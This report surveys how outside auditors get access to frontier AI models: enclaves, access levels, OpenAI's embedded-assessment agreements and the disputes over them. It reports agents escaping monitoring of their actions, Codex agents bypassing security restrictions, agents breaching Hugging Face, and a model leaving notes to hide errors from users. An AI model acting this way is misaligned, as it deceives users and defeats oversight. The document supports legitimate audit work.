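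These measures protect weights better than ideas. An auditor couldn't memorise 16.8 million numbers but could easily remember a model's hidden size or an unusual training method. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (October 2026), AI companies fear that evaluators working inside their offices could take such information to rivals. The precautions under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring an evaluator at one lab from working at another at the same time. Such a bar could weaken auditing, since few people have the necessary skills and auditors are useful partly because they can compare several developers.

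On-site work also takes up the developer's staff time. Charnock and colleagues note that few people at a company may know how to run the safeguards, and that they may be busy. They suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation and using standard terms to shorten negotiations.

Developers are beginning to try this approach. OpenAI reached agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) found that most outside evaluations had not included access to developers' live internal systems, and that earlier papers recommending on-site reviews had not specified what those reviews should involve.

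### Putting the model and the test in a sealed machine

Confidential computing uses hardware to reduce how much the auditor and the developer have to trust each other. It relies on a trusted execution environment, or enclave, which is a protected part of a computer that even the operating system can't read. According to Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper*, an enclave also disables debugging tools and can produce an attestation, a cryptographically signed statement of which code it is running.

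An audit in an enclave could work as follows. The developer and the auditor first agree on the code. The enclave starts and produces its attestation, which both sides check. The developer then sends the encrypted weights, the auditor sends the encrypted test, and the enclave receives the keys to unlock them. When the test finishes, only the agreed results leave the enclave. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) call this a verifiable clean room in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, a post they wrote for Tinfoil, which sells the technology.

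An early trial involved the UK AI Safety Institute, Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that Anthropic supplied GPT-2 and the institute supplied code that used a set of biology questions. Both the model and the questions were already public, so a leak would have done no harm. The trial showed that each side could approve or refuse every computation, and the evaluation itself took less than two hours.

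In August 2026 Google DeepMind used the method on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a proprietary model. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, AVERI tested it with unreleased prompts from MLCommons, a group that develops benchmarks, and Singapore's AI safety institute used its own prompts. According to Google DeepMind (2026), either the evaluator had previously had to reveal its questions or the developer had to hand over its weights. The pilot avoided both, but it only ran benchmark prompts, so it was still a black-box test and didn't show that an auditor could safely study hidden states this way.

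*Double Blind Evals* (2026), a paper on the pilot, identifies legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck, ahead of computing costs. Code review is hard to skip because a dishonest auditor could write code that hides weights in the last few digits of each test score, and the enclave would run it. Larger models would also need enclaves that span many machines, which the paper leaves as the next step.

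France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, warns in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that this hardware-based technology has vulnerabilities and lacks security certifications, though the agency still considers it a significant extra layer of defence. A developer might reasonably use the technology on its own premises but hesitate to send its most valuable weights to a machine that someone else controls.

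### A standard interface and a controlled exit

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, extends this approach to a model's internals. In its design, confidential computing protects the model and the test. A standard Evaluation Instrumentation Interface gives the auditor's code access to internal signals but not to the raw parameters. A controlled exit checks what leaves the system and is meant to limit how much of the model anyone could extract.

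The Brussels think tank Pour Demain has published a whitepaper on what appears to be the same architecture. McCann-Sayles and Verma list the operations it would allow: recording activations, steering, calculating gradients with respect to the input, and tracking which experts a mixture-of-experts model uses. These would cover most of the tests that an API user can't run. They also produce the signals that leak weights most easily, so the design's security depends heavily on controlling what leaves the system.

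The simplest way to limit extraction is to cap how much data can leave. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, fills 140 gigabytes. If an audit can export only 10 megabytes, the results can hold just one fourteen-thousandth as much data as the weights, however the auditor encodes them. Ten megabytes can hold about 1,200 hidden states of 4,096 numbers each, too few to recover all the weights of even one layer with 4,096 inputs. It can also hold 5 million probe scores, so the cap would barely restrict an auditor who does the analysis inside the enclave.

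A cap on how much data auditors can take out doesn't protect every secret. A model's hidden size fits in two bytes, and a short description of its architecture might be more useful to a competitor than several megabytes of weights. Even under a strict cap, enough data might get out to help someone train an imitation, which doesn't need the same weights. The cap also has to apply to all audits together, or several auditors could get around it by combining their results.

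The ICML paper includes a formal threat model, an analysis of the remaining risks and three ways of deploying the system that distribute trust differently, in the hope that each developer will accept at least one. According to the paper, the underlying confidential computing is ready for production use. This is compatible with ANSSI's warning, since a product can work reliably without being certified to resist attack. The paper presents the interface as a concrete design that still needs to be built and tested, and proposes a pilot facility.

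Pour Demain has tested part of the idea. It ran GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion parameters, inside an enclave with vllm-lens, an interpretability tool from the UK AI Security Institute. McCann-Sayles and Verma report that confidential computing made these runs 33.4% slower. They also give timings in seconds, apparently for a different model:

| Setup | Without confidential computing | With confidential computing | Slowdown |
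|---|---|---|---|
| Normal serving | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11% |
| Instructions sent one at a time | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33% |
| Instructions sent one at a time, with vllm-lens | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38% |

Normally the main processor records the hundreds of instructions needed to generate a token and replays them as a group. Replaying skips the code that the interpretability tool uses to copy activations between instructions, so the tool turns recording off. Each instruction then crosses the encrypted link between the main processor and the graphics chips separately.

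The percentages understate the full slowdown because they compare two setups that are both already slow. Reading activations inside an enclave took almost five times as long as normal, unprotected serving (2.168 against 0.445 seconds). Most of the slowdown comes from turning recording off, which McCann-Sayles and Verma think developers could avoid for layers the auditor isn't studying. Even a fivefold slowdown is tolerable for an audit that runs a few thousand prompts.

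Someone still has to decide which results are safe to release. *Auditor in a box*, a forum post, suggests replacing a human intermediary with a trusted language model inside the sealed machine, which could examine both sides' secrets and release only its conclusion. Secure multi-party computation, a cryptographic method, can also compute a joint result from private inputs. But according to the post, it can require too much computing and communication to be practical, and users must specify every computation formally. A language model would be more flexible, but its written report could reveal secrets by accident. It might also miss important evidence, as the AI auditor in AuditBench did.

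*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that academics broadly agree secure infrastructure can support deeper access, but that existing implementations fall short of what is possible.

### Checking that the audited model is the deployed one

A developer could submit a well-behaved model for the audit and serve a different one to the public. To help detect this, the enclave used for the audit can calculate a hash of the weights, a short fingerprint that changes if any weight changes, and include it in the attestation. If the public service also runs in an enclave, a user's software can request the hash of the model being served and compare it with the one from the audit.

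*Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a system of this kind and a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. The auditor and the developer load the tests and the model into the enclave, run the benchmarks and publish the signed results in a public registry, where users can check that they are dealing with the audited model. However, the developer also has to serve its customers from enclaves. McCann-Sayles and Verma estimate the overhead of NVIDIA's version at 5% to 7% in normal use, a small percentage but a large expense for a company with millions of customers.

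Without such a service, an auditor could use the ranking signatures and near-tied prompts described earlier. Code inside the enclave has access to the audited model's final layer, so it could check whether a token ranking from the public API is consistent with that layer and release only a yes or no. It could also find near-tied prompts for the auditor to send to the public service, though a mismatch on these prompts wouldn't prove deception.

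Attestation shifts the need for trust but doesn't remove it. In the Gemini pilot, the enclave ran Google's Confidential Space operating system. *Double Blind Evals* explains that the system's source code is open and outsiders have validated the build process, but nobody outside Google can reproduce an individual build exactly because each one includes private signing keys. The evaluators therefore had to trust Google for part of the proof that its own model was running as agreed. An enclave from a different cloud company would give them more independence.

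Even if the audited model matches the deployed one exactly, the match is only valid until the next update. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that audit findings list the conditions under which they hold and expire automatically when those conditions change. It also recommends combining occasional deep reviews with continuous automated checks for changes in the deployed system.

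### What the proposed levels of access would allow

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels for evaluating dangerous capabilities, each including everything in the one before. They relate these levels to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining it precisely.

| Level | Main additions to model access | What an interpreter could do |
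|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Text, full written reasoning, training checkpoints, a version without safety training, filters switched off | Change the prompt and count replies, read the reasoning, compare checkpoints |
| AL2 | Logprobs, sampling controls, fine-tuning on the evaluator's data | Measure log-odds directly, test whether fine-tuning reveals hidden abilities |
| AL3 | Activations, gradients, full logits, fine-tuning with a custom objective | Train probes and sparse autoencoders, patch and steer activations, run gradient-based searches |

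AL1 and AL2 allow at least 20 business days, and AL3 allows more. Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for models with significantly greater capabilities, and AL3 for cases such as a release decision that depends on the results. They consider AL2 clearly feasible for developers, which seems right because some public APIs still return logprobs and some have offered fine-tuning.

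For interpretability, the important step is from AL2 to AL3. Charnock and colleagues describe AL2 as grey-box access and elsewhere list activations as a grey-box signal. But their detailed requirements for AL2 omit activations, so a developer could meet them in full without letting an auditor train probes.

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British security think tank, has tried to establish a common vocabulary for types of access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) defines grey-box access as limited visibility into components such as logits or activations, and white-box access as full access to the weights, architecture, training data and documentation. The paper drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, and Google supported the project.

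RUSI defines white-box access differently from Charnock and colleagues. An auditor who could record and change any activation in an enclave, but never see the weights, would have white-box access on their scale and something closer to grey-box access on RUSI's. An agreement that grants "white-box access" therefore needs to list the permitted operations.

RUSI's framework is more useful for deciding which safeguards each kind of access needs. It rates six types of access, from sending prompts to using the developer's computing infrastructure, against seven risks: model theft, reconstruction of a model's capabilities, tampering with the model, bypassing its safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen login details, and access that continues after it should have ended. It assigns technical, procedural and contractual safeguards to the developer, the evaluator or both. For example, limits on exported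 activations would address theft and reconstruction, but not continued access through an account that someone forgot to close.

Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels rank audits by how much confidence they justify, not by which operations the auditor can perform. At AAL-1, which they describe as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly draw conclusions about a particular system. An auditor who ran probes on a model might have to take the company's word that the model it supplied was the deployed one. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company more broadly. They might then be able to check a probe's findings against training records.

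At AAL-3 auditors would take still less on trust, and at AAL-4 they could rule out any significant deception by the company. An interpretability researcher would then know that nobody had swapped the model, altered its activations or withheld another version. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 neither technically nor organisationally feasible yet and call for pilots.

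An audit can score high on one scale and low on the other. An auditor with AL3 access at AAL-1 could patch any hidden state, but the model might be one that the developer had prepared specially for the audit. At AAL-4 with only AL1 access, the auditor would know exactly which model was answering but could study only its outputs.

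## What access auditors have been given so far

Most of the designs in the previous section are still proposals. So far, developers have given auditors private APIs, internal documents and, since July 2026, supervised time in their offices. Activations rarely appear in the published terms. Of the four organisations that signed agreements with OpenAI in November 2026, only Goodfire, an interpretability company, has announced plans to study the models' internals.

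### What the rules require

Developers largely decide how much an outside evaluator sees. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, no law requires third-party evaluations or sets how extensive they should be. The EU's AI Act recommends that large developers use outside evaluators, but doesn't require it.

Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code calls for "appropriate" access, but that word gives an evaluator little basis for insisting on the access needed to train probes. The European Commission has a stronger basis when it evaluates a model itself, because the Act lets it request access.

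In the United States, the main commitment is a voluntary document from September 2026, which President Trump unveiled and OpenAI calls the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed it. They promised to monitor their systems' capabilities and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to have "an independent external auditor or evaluator" assess their safety practices. A company could plausibly keep the promise about auditors by showing an auditor its safety procedures, without giving access to any hidden states.

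Some US states have passed laws meant to encourage outside assessment, according to *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an advocacy group. But a legal mandate doesn't guarantee a useful audit. A 2021 New York City law requires audits of AI hiring tools, but CDT thinks its scope was too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

### Private APIs and unredacted documents

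Before 2026, an outside evaluation usually meant testing a model through an API shortly before its release. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol this way in June 2026 and listed the access it received (METR, 2026). It could query the final model and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards, and could read the raw chain of thought. It also received answers to a questionnaire about risk and a guide to setting up OpenAI's coding agent. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post about the results.

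METR's access was black-box, but much better than a paying customer gets. The raw chain of thought lets an evaluator read reasoning that customers see only in summary. To resample that reasoning from the middle, METR would also have needed an API that accepts edited reasoning, which isn't on its list.

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists the organization's evaluations since March 2023. METR evaluated the OpenAI and Anthropic models in partnership with those companies. The only models it evaluated without company involvement came from DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese developers that publish model weights.

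Evaluators often have little time. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, five business days with its Astra model before release. NPR reports that SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and ended up with four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators' working conditions, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Four days would have been short for white-box work even if OpenAI had offered it, since 240 person-hours weren't enough in the sandbagging game described earlier.

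Governments have had somewhat broader access. According to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*, in 2025 OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute internal policies, prototypes and model variants with some safeguards removed. The institute could also read the monitoring models' chain of thought, and it produced more than a dozen vulnerability reports.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) received early access to ChatGPT Agent, a system that can operate a computer. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI combined two software flaws with an attack on the agent itself. The combined attack succeeded about half the time. The CAISI and UK AISI projects were about security and misuse, so neither needed access to activations. UK AISI also does white-box research, including the sandbagging game, but its own red team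 had trained the models in that game.

Auditors have also been given documents. In early 2026, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risk that AI agents inside those companies could start operating outside their developers' control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* stated that, except where noted, no company had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions. In March, METR reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. In May, METR published a review of another of the company's reports, on whether Anthropic's models might cause a catastrophe by automating AI research.

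METR wrote two reviews of each Anthropic report, and the second accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public version. Seeing unpublished material can matter a great deal, because if a company left examples of failed monitoring out of its public report, readers would overestimate how well the monitoring works, and querying the model wouldn't correct the mistake.

### Inside the building

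METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, each had one researcher at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026 to examine how the company monitors its AI agents. The researchers could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI escorted them on site and supplied their computers, which never left the premises.

CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the evaluators found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's Codex agents to get around security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public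 got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The evaluators couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had removed.

These flaws were in the software around the model. An auditor could have had every activation in the network and still missed them.

In July, OpenAI's agents had also breached Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model couldn't have caught this incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model may also do harm inside the company long before release, and the risk depends partly on company procedures, such as whether monitors cover every place the model runs. Apollo concludes that evaluators need the same access as employees.

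In September, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, said they would welcome outside evaluators with employee-level access. The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR, replied on 18 September with an open letter, also signed by the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Under the signatories' conditions, reported in The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026), evaluators would have the same access to systems, data, tools and offices as the company's own assessors. They would also be able to reach the board, publish their results and work without fear of retaliation, and each company would admit several evaluators with different specialities.

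Anthropic's first partner was Accenture, a consulting firm whose staff are due to get employee-like access. Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed this possible conflict of interest. Employee-like access could include activations, since Anthropic's own researchers use them, but a consulting firm may not want to train probes.

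### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its agreements with four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. In a passage ITPro quotes, the company promised them some of what its own staff work with, such as code, saved versions of models, training data and monitoring tools, as well as conversations with the people who built them. The terms differ considerably between assessors.

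| Assessor | Task | Access to models | Other access | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research (six people, four months) | Find out whether models secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice | Queries to selected models and training checkpoints | Relevant code and data, training results with reasoning and rewards, monitoring records, approved staff | Not listed |
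| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples from relevant checkpoints | Training and test transcripts, monitoring records | Not listed |
| Transluce (six weeks) | Judge OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar problems | A handful of models with raw chain of thought, at least one of them internal-only | Selected internal tests, many transcripts, safety documents | Not listed |
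| Goodfire | Monitor and debug training runs | Analysis of internals with its own software | Not specified | Implied |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out Apollo's four questions: whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable.

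*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an unusual rule about what Apollo can publish from its conversations with OpenAI staff. If an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week, for example, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, such as from logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

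Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of one assessor's conditions. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must approve each member of the team. Transluce can publish results only about released models, so its findings on the internal-only model will go only to OpenAI and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee will receive the unredacted report, and Transluce can take disputes to it.

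OpenAI can ask for redactions to Apollo's and Transluce's reports, but both assessors can publicly explain how the redactions affected their conclusions. Transluce will also list which access requests OpenAI approved and which it declined. This is an improvement on the summer, when METR and Redwood had no comparable right.

In October, METR proposed a method for assessing unreleased models in which evaluators would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. Mother Jones found a footnote in OpenAI's announcement acknowledging that the scope agreed with METR is narrower than this proposal. Within the chosen training run, METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments. METR and OpenAI also have a preliminary agreement for another test of OpenAI's monitoring.

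### How much of this concerns internals

Outside Goodfire's agreement, very little of the access given to auditors is white-box. METR's terms allow it to sample from checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's weights, and Apollo's allow it to send them queries. Both will therefore be studying outputs, though from versions of the model that customers never see. Charnock and colleagues' scale places access to checkpoints and full written reasoning at the lowest of its three levels.

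Three of the agreements allow assessors to run their own tests or tools, and Goodfire will bring its own software. But permission to run tools doesn't necessarily include access to hidden states, since tools can also run on a model's transcripts. Transluce will use "some" of its own tooling, and its published terms don't indicate that the tools will read activations.

This hardly matters for several of the questions. The training transcripts and the rewards the model received for them are the obvious place to start when checking whether training rewarded deception. OpenAI has reported that during training GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes advising future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. Anyone could find such notes by reading the transcripts, without using a probe.

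Apollo Research's question about detectability is harder to answer from text, because a model may recognise a test or plan something without writing it down. Apollo argued in May that external evaluators need white-box access for this reason. Six months later, its published terms with OpenAI don't include it. Apollo can ask for more access, and activations would be a sensible first request.

Goodfire, the assessor that works on model internals, has the least to do with public accountability. OpenAI describes its own researchers as the primary audience for Goodfire's findings, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, which seems fair. It may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it won't give outsiders much of a check on the company.

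### The dispute over independence

Critics' main complaint is that OpenAI still controls the assessments. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the assessors' scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where they might learn what worries staff. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

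Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI had recently fired, made a similar criticism. He had been the technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face breach. He called Altman's promise of employee-like access an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to quietly retreat from. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

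The assessors have better access than a private API would give them, but less than Altman promised. They don't claim to have employee-like access. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, but that it will see information external evaluators generally haven't had. Apollo calls its pilot an ambitious first step. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements, since nobody forced OpenAI to sign them, but concludes that they don't meet Altman's commitment.

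Evaluators depend on the companies they evaluate. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that companies can almost dictate terms, and that only legal mandates would change this. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but has disclosed that free use of their products and access to unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with them. It also shares a building with some of their staff. The field has a few dozen organisations worldwide, so evaluators with the right skills and no connection to a developer are hard to find.

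Better terms of access would still leave the problem of making the results useful, which Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses. For example, two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher from another nonprofit, spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face breach. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose output, Greenblatt wrote, was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Activations would have added far more data and taken longer to interpret.

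Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that in early December Alex Meinke, head of research at Apollo, one of the assessors, accused OpenAI of not providing the access it had promised. He wrote that the company had interpreted the entire scope of the assessment as part of the training of one model. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access and was trying to influence decisions during ongoing talks. Chen said that the evaluators had access to the company's largest reinforcement learning run, transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo could request more.

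Neither has publicly named a request that OpenAI refused, so it's hard to judge who is right about the terms. But if Meinke's description is accurate, Apollo can't properly answer its own questions. A clean result from one part of one model's training wouldn't show that the rest of the training was clean, or that models behave well when OpenAI's staff use them. Nightingale's researchers expect that Apollo will probably have to report an inconclusive result. Apollo's agreement at least allows it to publish that result and explain what was missing.
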